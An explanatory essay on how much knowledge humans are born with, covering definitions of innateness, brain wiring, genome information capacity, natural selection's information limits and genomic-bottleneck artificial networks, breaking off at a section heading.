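# How Much Knowledge Humans Are Born With: Evidence from the Genome, the Newborn Brain and Learning Machines

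## What "innate" means and how a genome builds a brain

Human abilities come from both the genome, the full set of DNA a person inherits, and experience. The genome guides the growth of the body and the brain. Experience starts in the womb, where a fetus can already hear, and continues for life. How much each contributes to the adult mind is one of the oldest questions in philosophy. Plato argued that a slave boy with no schooling already had knowledge of geometry, whereas John Locke compared the mind at the start of life to white paper. Geneticists, neuroscientists, developmental psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers now study this question with experiments.

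Within minutes of birth, babies turn toward three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth, and they prefer this pattern to the same one upside down. An adult recognises thousands of people, and also reads and talks. Some of the knowledge an adult uses to do this may have been present at birth, but some clearly was not, since nobody is born knowing a neighbour's face. It is difficult to separate the two, and the word "innate" has added to the confusion.

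### Innate, present at birth, heritable, genetically specified

In 1991 the biologist Patrick Bateson counted six meanings of "innate", among them present at birth, not learned, shared by the whole species and unchanging throughout development. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). They rejected some definitions because no trait meets them, such as being determined by genes alone, and others because every trait meets them. Eight definitions remained, and it is still an open question whether the properties they describe tend to occur together.

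Problems arise when people confuse one meaning with another, for example by concluding that experience cannot alter an ability because a baby shows it on its first day. Bateson's own work on imprinting, the process by which a young bird attaches itself to a parent, had shown that traits that appear very early can be highly sensitive to the environment. Scientific training does not seem to prevent this confusion. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave people descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song was fixed, typical of the species or useful to the bird. Scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a song innate because it had just one of these features.

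In research on infants, the most workable definition of an innate ability is one that develops without experience of the thing it concerns. The psychologist Gary Marcus uses a similar definition, "acquired independently of learning", in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, gives a stricter one in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), under which a cognitive system is innate if it already works in the infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to.

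Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff" illustrates this definition. Gibson placed animals on a platform between a shallow drop and a deep one, both covered with glass so that they were safe to walk on. Spelke (2023) recounts in *Précis of What Babies Know* that rats reared in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats reared in the dark at first walked on both sides. Over the next few days, as their vision improved, they began to avoid the deep side, even though they had walked on it safely. Their avoidance of a drop is innate in the sense that it required experience of light but not of falling.

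Innate abilities can be absent at birth. Puberty, for example, begins more than a decade after birth, and nobody learns it. Abilities present at birth can also be learned, because a newborn has already had months in the womb in which to learn. In a 1980 experiment by Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer, which *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen* reviews, babies changed the way they sucked on a pacifier to hear their own mother reading a nursery rhyme. They had spent at most twelve hours with her since birth, so they most likely learned her voice in the womb. A recent experiment makes learning after birth a less likely explanation. In *Prenatal linguistic exposure shapes language brain responses at birth* (Gervain, 2025), 39 fetuses heard a story in their family's language and in a foreign one during the last month of pregnancy. Within three days of birth, their brains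 responded similarly to both languages, but differently to a foreign language they had never heard.

Heritability is different from innateness. It is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences, so it applies only to traits that vary. Having one head is innate, but it has no measurable heritability because everyone has one. Every reader had to learn to read, yet some of the difference between good and poor readers is associated with differences in their genes.

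"Genetically specified" is the least clear of these terms. Taken literally, genes code only for the order of amino acids in proteins, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Their other effects come through a long chain of causes that includes the environment. In many reptiles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female, even when the eggs are genetically identical. The deciding information comes from outside the genome, although no learning takes place. It also makes no sense to ask how many centimetres of one person's height came from genes, because nobody can develop without an environment. The phrase is useful only in a looser sense, for cases where the genome supplies the information that sends development down one course rather than another.

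Some philosophers would drop the word "innate" altogether. In *Conceived This Way*, Northcott and Piccinini defend it but treat innateness as a matter of degree. They define a trait as innate to the extent that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it. The way a brain gets its wiring shows that this definition fits the biology better than a yes-or-no one.

### From genes to wiring

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along a longer fibre, the axon. It passes signals to other neurons at contacts called synapses. The human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with more than a thousand synapses each. Its folded outer sheet, the cortex, is heavily involved in recognising things, planning and using language. The structures below the cortex are called subcortical. Two of them matter for processing faces: the superior colliculus,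 which receives signals from the eyes and helps to turn the gaze, and the amygdala, which plays a large part in emotion. Much of the cortex matures slowly after birth, so many researchers look to these deeper structures to explain what newborns do.

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genome. Cells differ because they express different genes, meaning they use different parts of the genome to make proteins. Chemical signals from neighbouring cells switch genes on and off, so a cell's position in the embryo largely determines what type it becomes. According to Marcus, over 90% of human genes are active at some point in brain development. These genes control how cells divide, specialise and migrate to their places, and when some of them die.

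Next the axons grow, and molecules along the way attract or repel their tips. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry guessed that neurons carry chemical tags that match them to the right partners. *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in fruit flies. A fly has about fifty types of smell neuron, and each type connects to its own type of partner deeper in the brain. One type responds to a male scent and normally discourages males from courting other males. Lyu and colleagues changed the amounts of five surface proteins in that type alone. Two changes made it repel its old partner, two removed the adhesion that had held it to that partner, and one removed its repulsion from a new partner. Nearly all the axons switched to the new partner, which belongs to a pathway that promotes courtship. The new partner now responded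 to the male scent, and the altered males courted other males far more than normal flies do. Changing the proteins one at a time had only slight effects.

So a handful of molecules can determine how an animal responds to a smell, without any learning. Flies are a favourable case because their smell circuit has few cell types and follows the same plan in every individual, whereas human cortex has no such one-to-one plan.

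Neurons also find their partners through trial and error, combined with surface molecules. A fly's smell axon grows several branches along its way, and only those that touch the right partner last. Mammal brains do something similar on a much larger scale, forming a large surplus of synapses and later pruning it.

Which synapses survive depends partly on which neurons fire and when. This firing can arise without input from the outside world. In mice that cannot yet see, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across the retina and reach the superior colliculus, in patterns like those the animal's surroundings will later produce on its eyes as it moves. Spelke suggests that these waves may build or sharpen depth perception before the animal first sees anything. But much of the brain's structure develops without such activity. Mice with a mutation that stops their synapses from transmitting signals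 still grow a brain with the normal basic structure by birth.

After birth, sensory activity keeps adjusting connections through much the same machinery, so there is no boundary in the tissue where the innate part ends. It also means that the genome supplies rules for wiring the brain rather than a simple wiring diagram. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such rules, such as connecting to the nearest neighbours, connecting to cells with a certain surface marker, or repeating a column of cells across the whole sheet. Rules like these can wire a network of any size, but they produce regular, repetitive structure. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that it is much less obvious how they could produce something as specific as a spider's web or a rat's fear of the smell of a fox.

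### What could be in place before experience

A brain might start life with many different things, and "innate knowledge" is only one of them. Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats in which the mind represents things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to it. It cannot be exactly zero, since a system with no way of learning would learn nothing. The terms can also vary separately: a single general-purpose mechanism could, in principle, draw on a large stock of innate knowledge about language.

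For experiments on babies and animals a finer division is more useful.

| Form | What exists before the relevant experience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finished skill | The whole behaviour | Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their own species, even after foster mothers of another species have reared them |
| Detector | A circuit that responds to one kind of thing | Zebrafish larvae have a pathway for small moving prey |
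| Bias of attention | A tendency to look at or listen to some things more than others | Newborn babies look more at a face-like pattern |
| Layout | An arrangement of areas and connections, with no content about particular things | Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in visual cortex |
| Learning rule | A way in which experience changes connections, and limits on what it can easily teach | Young birds imprint on a parent |
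| Reward or drive | Things an animal seeks or avoids before any lesson | Rats avoid the smell of fox urine |

Real behaviour often mixes several of these. William McDougall's 1908 definition of an instinct included a disposition to notice certain objects, feel a particular excitement at them and act toward them in a particular way. It therefore combined a detector, a bias of attention, a drive and the beginnings of a skill. Distinguishing these matters because they leave very different amounts to learn. Zebrafish larvae with a prey pathway can hunt, whereas a baby that merely prefers patterns with more elements in the upper half doesn't know what a face is, but its preference will give it many examples to learn from in its first weeks. William James made a similar point in 1890 when he wrote that most instincts exist to give rise to habits and then fade.

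An innate layout leaves the most to be learned. The first time young rats explore outside the nest, they form a map of space in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Individual cells there fire when the rat is in a particular place. The readiness to make such maps is innate, but the rat learns each map by exploring.

### Three positions

Spelke holds that infants begin with at least six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The systems work automatically and represent properties that the senses do not detect directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. Their content is abstract and contains little detail. For example, young infants' representations of objects do not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. Spelke thinks children learn fast because they already have the right broad categories.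 Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that the theory treats these systems as products of evolution and leaves out how they develop in the individual. Other critics think that six systems are too few.

Margaret Livingstone and Michael Arcaro, who study monkeys, think that the specialised regions of visual cortex can develop without innate categories. Monkeys are born with a retinotopic map, the layout in the table above. Faces repeatedly fall on the centre of the retina, and the cells that process the centre already respond best to simple properties that faces happen to have, such as curvature. With enough exposure, that part of the cortex becomes a region for faces. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) respond by asking why those cells would have such convenient properties unless evolution had fitted them to things that matter for survival.

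Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed two mechanisms. The first, CONSPEC, is present at birth and directs the baby's gaze towards blobs arranged like a face. The second, CONLEARN, starts out unspecialised and becomes tuned to faces through what the baby sees. Giorgio Vallortigara, who works with newly hatched chicks, also argues that an innate detector, perhaps an ancient and subcortical one, steers later learning. The claim is about face detection, which means telling that something is a face. In every theory, recognising whose face it is depends on learning.

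The second and third positions can be combined. A subcortical detector could keep a baby's eyes on faces while a cortex with no innate information about faces learns from what lands on the centre of the retina. Researchers still dispute whether a baby's first glance at a face requires anything specific to faces, or only cruder visual preferences that faces happen to satisfy.

### Why AI researchers took up the question

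An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Training usually starts from random connection strengths, but programmers can still build knowledge into the system in other ways. In October 2017 Marcus debated the point with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field. Marcus listed ten things that an AI system might need built in, and LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. That month the company DeepMind announced a program that had mastered the board game Go "starting tabula rasa". Marcus pointed out that its programmers had supplied the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and a network design suited to patterns that can occur anywhere on the board.

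The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from circuits that the genome has already laid down, and that these circuits also make later learning quick. Much of the later discussion starts from this paper. Image-classifying networks of the time learned from enormous numbers of labelled examples, more than ten million in one case. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to collect as many. LeCun and others inferred that children must have a far better way of learning from unlabelled data. Zador thought that this could not be the whole explanation, because many animals have even less time to learn than children do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt.

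On this account, optimisation happens in two nested loops. Evolution shapes an animal's starting point across generations, and learning builds on it within a single life. Training an artificial neural network does the work of both, so Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as apt a name for it as "supervised learning". Natural selection should favour early competence when the environment is stable, and learning when it changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eater, for example, may inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the fruit is.

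Zador's claim that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning is out of date, but his argument about data does not depend on it. A more serious reservation is that his best examples are spiders, colts and mice, and he grants that humans are an outlier, with perhaps the longest period of learning of any animal. Anything evolution passes on must also fit in the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections.

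## How much information the genome can hold

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. Picking one out of four takes two yes-or-no answers, so a base can carry at most 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, so it can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes (MB) at eight bits to the byte. Zador compares the amount to an hour or so of streaming video. Most cells hold two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information.

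The 775 MB figure is the amount of information the genome could hold. Much human DNA seems to be close to noise, since its exact letters make no known difference to the body. Genome size also doesn't track an animal's complexity. The marbled lungfish has more than forty times as much DNA as a human, enough to hold over 30 gigabytes. A better estimate of what people inherit would count only the DNA whose sequence affects the body.

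### The part that evolution has conserved

Biologists find the DNA that matters by comparing species. When a mutation harms its carriers, they leave fewer descendants and the mutation tends to disappear. Positions that matter therefore differ less between species than they would through mutation and chance alone. Biologists call these positions constrained.

Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, compared the genomes of 240 species. They scored each human base by how much more or less it had changed than expected from the remains of ancient repeated sequences, which probably do nothing and so mutate freely. The scores imply that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the genome, are constrained, meaning they changed less than expected. At 2 bits each, that is 83 MB. About 101 million bases (3.26% of the genome,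 or 25 MB) met a stricter threshold for identifying individual constrained bases, set so that about 5% of those identified would be wrong.

The smaller number depends heavily on the cut-off. When Christmas and colleagues accepted 20% false alarms, the share of constrained bases rose from 3.26% to 7.56%. The larger number depends on how many species are compared, since similar methods had given a minimum of about 5% when applied to far fewer mammals.

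Both numbers leave out some functional DNA. The comparison covers roughly a hundred million years, so a sequence that gained its function only in recent human ancestors looks the same as DNA with no function. The comparison also misses much of the turnover in which a functional element decays in one place while another takes over its function elsewhere. Turnover is common in regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active. In some classes of regulatory element, about a fifth exist only in primates. Selection on a base may also be too weak to distinguish from chance variation.

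In another respect the numbers are too high, because a constrained base rarely carries its full 2 bits. Genes encode proteins in groups of three bases, and in many groups any of the four bases will work in third place. Christmas and colleagues found that 74.1% of positions were constrained where every possible change alters the protein, compared with 18.5% where no change does. A position that works equally well with either of two bases carries 1 bit. Regulatory proteins often bind to a family of similar sequences, so positions in their binding sites can also carry less than 2 bits.

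The 83 MB figure is the number of positions multiplied by the most information each could hold, and the true amount of useful information could be higher or lower. *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* (Jiang and Xu, 2010) instead uses combinatorial formulas to estimate the least genomic information needed to build an organism. For humans, the estimate is hundreds of millions of bits (tens of megabytes), or about 13% of the genome.

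### The brain's wiring as a list

The human cortex has about ten billion neurons, or 10¹⁰. Suppose each neuron had a number, and the genome listed the number of every neuron it connects to. Naming one neuron out of 10¹⁰ takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits. With 10⁴ synapses per neuron, the whole list takes

10¹⁰ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 33 bits ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about 400 terabytes, or roughly half a million times what the genome could hold even if every base were used only to specify the cortex. Zador gets nearly the same total for the whole brain, using ten times as many neurons, a tenth as many synapses per neuron, and 37 bits per synapse. Both totals include only the information needed to specify which neurons connect. Specifying the strength of each connection would take a few more bits per synapse.

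The number of bits needed to list the brain's connections depends on how the list is written. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) uses one yes-or-no entry for every possible pair among 10¹¹ neurons, which takes 10²² bits, although nearly all the entries would be "no". *Lost in translation* uses one bit per synapse, which is too little to specify where the synapse goes but still adds up to 10¹⁴ bits. Because most synapses are local, a shorter code could pick each target from, say, a thousand neighbours, using 10 bits per synapse instead of 33. All of these totals exceed what the genome can hold.

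| What is stored | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Individually constrained human bases | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 25 MB |
| All human bases estimated as constrained | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 83 MB |
| Whole human genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 775 MB |
| One bit per synapse, whole brain | 10¹⁴ | 12.5 terabytes |
| List of every target, cortex only | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | about 400 terabytes |
| Entry for every possible pair of neurons | 10²² | about 1 billion terabytes |

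A small animal's genome can be large enough to list every connection in its nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A full table of possible connections has 302 × 302 entries, which takes about 90,000 bits, one bit for each entry. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the worm's genome, with about 10⁸ bases, can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits. The table would take up less than a two-thousandth of that, so a worm could in principle inherit all its wiring as a list. The human genome is only about thirty times larger than the worm's, but the human cortex has about thirty million times as many neurons as the worm.

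### How much information selection can build up

The genome's capacity is one limit on what people inherit. Another is natural selection, which has to put the information into the genome and then protect it from copying errors. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate how much information selection could protect. If half of all young fail to reproduce, selection halves the options, which Yudkowsky counted as 1 bit per generation for the entire species. Copying errors change about one base in a hundred million per generation. Each harmful error eventually causes one death, however mild, because a milder error spreads to more carriers before it kills one of them. One bit of selection per generation could then maintain at most about a hundred million meaningful bases, or 25 MB.

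The result matches the 25 MB of individually constrained bases by coincidence. The simulation Yudkowsky wrote to check the argument did not produce the predicted limit. He added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation, but still defended the older idea that evolution has a limit of this kind.

A later summary on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, explains the mistake. One death can remove many harmful mutations together, because animals that die young tend to carry more of them than average. If the average animal carries M harmful mutations and mating is random, animals typically differ from one another by about √M. If the half with the most mutations leaves no offspring, the average falls by about √M in one generation. The amount of DNA that selection can maintain is then proportional to the inverse square of the error rate, rather than to its inverse. At one error per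 hundred million bases, that would be 10¹⁶ bases, far more than any genome has. The calculation assumes that selection always removes exactly the worst half, which never happens in nature, but it shows that the 25 MB ceiling has no basis.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He described a program in which the programmer can choose only K bits, and most of the code arises at random or follows from earlier code. All of the code might still do something useful, because the chosen bits interact with the rest. Similarly, a limit on how much of the genome selection can choose doesn't limit how much DNA has a function.

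Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, worked out a more general theory. Their measure compares evolution as it happens with evolution in which fitness makes no difference. Suppose one could rerun a population's history many times. Let φ(g) be the probability of finding the genome g at the end without selection, and ψ(g) the probability of finding it with selection. The information that selection has put into the genome is

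D = Σ ψ(g) log₂ [ψ(g) / φ(g)],

summed over all possible genomes. If selection always produces the same base at a position that would otherwise be random, that position contributes 2 bits. If it only tilts a choice between two variants from 50–50 to 60–40, the position contributes about 0.03 bits.

A genome can hold a lot of information even if no single position looks important. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with a thousand positions in the genome, each with a better and a worse variant. Selection on each position was so weak that it contributed only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to the better variant being about twice as common as the worse one, but together the positions held 88 bits. An animal would typically have around 670 better variants, whereas without selection nearly all animals would have between 450 and 550.

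Their main result is an upper limit on how quickly this information can grow:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for species in which selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is 1 bit. Weak selection is the most efficient kind. Selection that only slightly raises a new mutation's odds of spreading can gain up to N bits for each unit of cost, while selection that forces the mutation through the whole population in one generation gains 1 bit. Earlier theorists missed this because they left chance out of their models, and they concluded that a species could gain no more than C.

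For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of about 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, so in a million generations selection could in theory add 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. They consider this unlikely because some selection was surely strong and wasteful, and selection that changes direction erases information it added earlier.

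Nobody has proved a general limit on how much information selection can maintain. Hledík and colleagues calculated cases in which weak selection on independently inherited positions could maintain about N/u bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size and u is the error rate per base. With 10,000 individuals and one error per hundred million bases, that is 10¹² bits, over a hundred times the capacity of the genome. Real genomes fall short of this because neighbouring positions are inherited together and because the effect of one gene often depends on others. Even so, the size of the genome may be a tighter limit than the power of selection. The DNA outside the constrained 10.7% could therefore hold considerable information, spread too thinly for comparisons between species to detect.

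### Why nobody can subtract a brain's share

All these figures cover the whole body. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky estimates the brain's share. He starts from 750 MB and supposes that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest holds the rules for wiring neurons. Anything innate in human thinking would have to fit into the remaining 7.5 MB.

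The 90% is roughly in line with the estimate that 10.7% of the genome is constrained, although weakly selected DNA could change that estimate. The tenth for the brain is not based on any measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it, because most of the genes that help to build the brain also work in other organs. The Hox genes, which are among the most constrained in mammals, lay out the body from head to tail. Damage to one group of them can deform the limbs, yet the same family also determines which motor neurons form at each level of the spinal cord. Excluding these genes from the brain's share would omit instructions it needs, but including them would also count instructions for legs. The only safe figure for the brain is an upper limit, the information in the entire genome.

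Commenters on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* doubted that the estimate could support the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from it. One expected the 7.5 MB to contain learning rules, the layout of networks, a reward system and reflexes, much like the code AI researchers write before they train a model. Yudkowsky thought it also included machinery for more specific tasks, such as catching cheats. His evidence was a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. They do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but well when it is about who may drink alcohol.

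A commenter replied that familiar content alone might explain the difference, and tried the puzzle on text-davinci-003, an early language model from OpenAI. The model failed the abstract version in all ten trials but solved a version about hands on hot stoves in nine of ten. Nobody had built a cheat detector into the model, and the stove version is not about cheating. Ten trials on one model do not settle how people solve the puzzle. But a few megabytes would be enough for either account, so we can't use the size of the genome to choose between them.

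### The egg and the womb

A child inherits more than the genome. DNA does nothing in a dish of water because it needs a living egg, with the machinery that reads genes and makes proteins, and a human egg needs a womb. If the egg and womb also carry information, the total might be much larger than 775 MB.

A calculation for bacteria probably supports the objection less than it appears to. *The Role of Cell Membrane Information Reception, Processing, and Communication* cites an old estimate by the biophysicist Harold Morowitz that the three-dimensional structure of one *E. coli* bacterium contains 2 × 10¹¹ bits of information, whereas its genome can hold about 10⁷. Much of the information in the structure is probably about where each molecule is at a given moment. Those positions change constantly, and a daughter cell does not inherit them.

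Most of the egg's machinery is also a product of DNA. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the genome and the cell that reads it as specifying each other, because the genome is useless without the cell and contains the instructions for building it. The mother's genome, which built the egg and the womb, passed through the same bottleneck a generation earlier. There are exceptions. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn showed that when some rows of surface hairs on the single-celled organism *Paramecium* point the wrong way, its descendants inherit the reversed rows without any change in DNA. To add to innate knowledge, however, such a structure would have to influence particular connections in the brain, survive copying over many generations and respond to selection.

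The womb and the outside world can shorten the genome's instructions. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) points out that the environment can supply a signal that development needs, so the genome doesn't have to. But responding to a signal also takes innate machinery. Yudkowsky gives the example of an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold provides little more than a yes-or-no signal, while the genome has to provide the coat, a sensor for cold and a link between them. Such an animal needs more innate machinery than one whose coat is always thick.

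The womb could also supply detailed information, such as the sound of the mother's voice, but whatever a fetus picks up this way counts as learned. Nor could the womb close the gap between what the genome can hold and what a complete list of cortical connections would require. To deliver that list by birth, it would have to send about 140 million bits per second from conception onwards, each to the right neuron.

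### What the gap rules out

The genome is clearly too small to list the connections of the cortex one by one, but a short set of growth rules can produce a large structure that is alike in every member of a species. Similarly, a program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi, and it prints the same digits on every computer. Only wiring that follows no rule would take too much information to inherit. *Lost in translation* is therefore wrong to infer from the genome's small size that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. Brains do differ in their fine wiring, partly because growth is noisy. As *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* notes, random variation in gene activity and in the surroundings means that one genome does not lead to exactly one brain.

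*Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* concludes instead that a full map of the brain's connections must be hugely redundant. It relies on a theorem about data compression by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, under which nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produced it. This is correct for the part of a newborn's wiring that comes from growth rules alone, but less convincing for an adult, whose brain has also taken in decades of data through the senses.

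Biologists have some idea of how such a short genome could produce a brain. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain list of a mouse brain's connections would take up about 10 terabytes, and proposes that the genome's compressed information is expanded through cell division. Each time a cell divides, its daughter cells inherit a slightly different pattern of active genes, so related cells end up close together with similar patterns. These patterns form gradients across the brain that growing axons can follow without needing an address for every target. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a type of AI program that stores a compressed summary and produces full examples from it. In this comparison, the summary is shaped by evolution and expanded during development. Compression on this scale doesn't have to ruin the result. In *Distilling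 a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), simulated networks grown from a far smaller network performed as well as networks trained directly.

Information can be compressed only if it has a pattern. There are 2ⁿ different texts of n bits, so they can describe at most 2ⁿ different brains. The conceivable wirings of a cortex far outnumber the short texts, so almost all of them have no short description. One rule can generate a multiplication table of any size, but arbitrary facts have to be stored in full. A directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers, for example, takes about 4 MB in any code.

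The genome has room for a large vocabulary. Storing the sounds of 20,000 words, at six sounds per word and forty sounds to choose from, would take about 80 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the constrained DNA. Lack of space therefore cannot explain why babies are born without a vocabulary. A better explanation is that words change too quickly. At the theoretical maximum of 600 bits per generation, selection would need more than a thousand generations, or roughly 30,000 years, to add that list to the genome, and the language would have changed beyond recognition long before then.

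A face detector would need much less information, and faces have kept the same arrangement for far longer than any language has existed. A grid of 16 by 16 squares, each marked as dark, light or unimportant, is enough to draw two eyes above a mouth and takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. The genome therefore has room for an innate template for faces. The difficulty is in building it, because growth rules that cannot address individual neurons would have to connect cells that respond to dark patches in the right arrangement, and do so reliably in every baby.

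## Artificial networks that perform before any training

Researchers can test whether a short set of rules is enough to wire an artificial network that works straight away. They look for a compact description of the network's connections, rebuild the network from that description alone, and measure how well it performs before any further training. Shuvaev and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024, using a method they called the genomic bottleneck algorithm.

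### A small network that wires a large one

The algorithm uses two networks. The large one stands for the brain and does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one stands for the genome and only generates the connection strengths of the large one.

Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. Shuvaev and colleagues compare each position in the label to a molecular tag that the neuron either carries or lacks. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons builds the whole large network.

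For the digit task, each label has ten positions, so the genome network has twenty inputs. The labels of neurons that receive the image encode their place in it, with five positions for the column and five for the row. Neurons that receive neighbouring parts of the image therefore have similar labels, which makes it easy for the genome network to treat them alike.

The goal is a small genome network that builds a good large network. Shuvaev and colleagues write it as minimising

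J = E₀(G) + λH(G).

G is the genome network, and E₀(G) is the error of the large network it builds, before that large network is itself trained. H(G) is the amount of information in the genome network, and λ sets how heavily that information is penalized. In practice, the researchers measured the information by the number of adjustable values in the genome network. They fixed that number in advance and then reduced the error as far as they could.

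Training alternates between the two networks. The large network starts with random connections and trains briefly on the task, using 10,000 images per round for digits. The genome network then trains to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. It has far too few adjustable values to copy them exactly, so it captures the regularities but loses the detail. Its approximation replaces the large network's connections at the start of the next round. Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 rounds for each image task.

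### What survived the compression

| Task | Adjustable values in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

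Each image task has ten categories, so guessing would give 10%. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connection strengths in the digit network, its score before training fell to that level. Its success therefore depended on which neurons were strongly connected, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak connections.

The method also worked on two video games, BeamRider and Space Invaders. The BeamRider network had 3.3 million adjustable values, and its score before training stayed close to the trained score at up to about 3,500-fold compression. This is less impressive than it sounds, because training only doubled the score of a random network.

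In a harder task, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run as fast as possible. Its network had only 6,092 adjustable values, and Shuvaev and colleagues focused on 4.9-fold compression, which let the cheetah run well from the first attempt. Ordinary training often produced odd movements, such as tumbling or sliding on its back, whereas the compressed networks ran normally. When the experimenters increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network ran badly at first but adapted faster than an uncompressed one, which had to unlearn its odd movements. Compression seems to have removed solutions that worked only in one setting.

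Genome networks did not always help with new tasks. One trained on digits gave no advantage on pictures of clothing, and the large network it built learned them slightly more slowly than a network with random connections. On photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but then improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same score.

Transfer from photographs to images of house numbers worked better. A network that started from the compressed photograph network needed about one pass through the house-number images instead of about twenty, the same reduction as when it started from the uncompressed network. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple features. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers had specialised in distinguishing the categories in the photographs, such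 as aeroplanes and cats.

### How far the result carries over to brains

The experiment shows that a network can do a task immediately after being built from a description hundreds of times smaller than itself, but the compression ratios partly reflect how oversized the original networks were. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with no middle layer and 7,840 connections reaches 93% on the same digits when trained directly. The genome network that gave 94% had 1,973 adjustable values, which is 322 times fewer than the connections in the original network but only about four times fewer than those in the simple network that does nearly as well.

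Even the highest ratios are far below the half-million-fold compression that the human cortex would need if it used the whole genome. Larger networks may allow higher ratios, because the minimum size of the genome network grows very slowly with the number of neurons. Ten binary digits can give about a thousand neurons different labels, and 34 can do so for ten billion. But this minimum is only the size needed to tell neurons apart, and nobody has shown that such a small genome network could build a cortex that does anything useful.

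The search method also differs from evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each value would affect the error and then adjusts all the values accordingly. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Each round of their method also writes what the large network has learned back into the genome network, whereas animals do not pass on their learning in this way. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that selection can have a similar effect. If animals that learn a skill quickly leave more offspring, later generations may come to have it from birth, a process called the Baldwin effect.

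The count also leaves out some of the innate structure, because the experimenters themselves chose the number of layers and, for photographs, a design that applies the same small filters across the whole image. They also gave each layer its own genome network, while every part of a real brain develops from the same genome. The experiment shows that compact descriptions of working networks exist, but not whether evolution could find them or whether growing tissue could carry them out.

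### Rules closer to those of development

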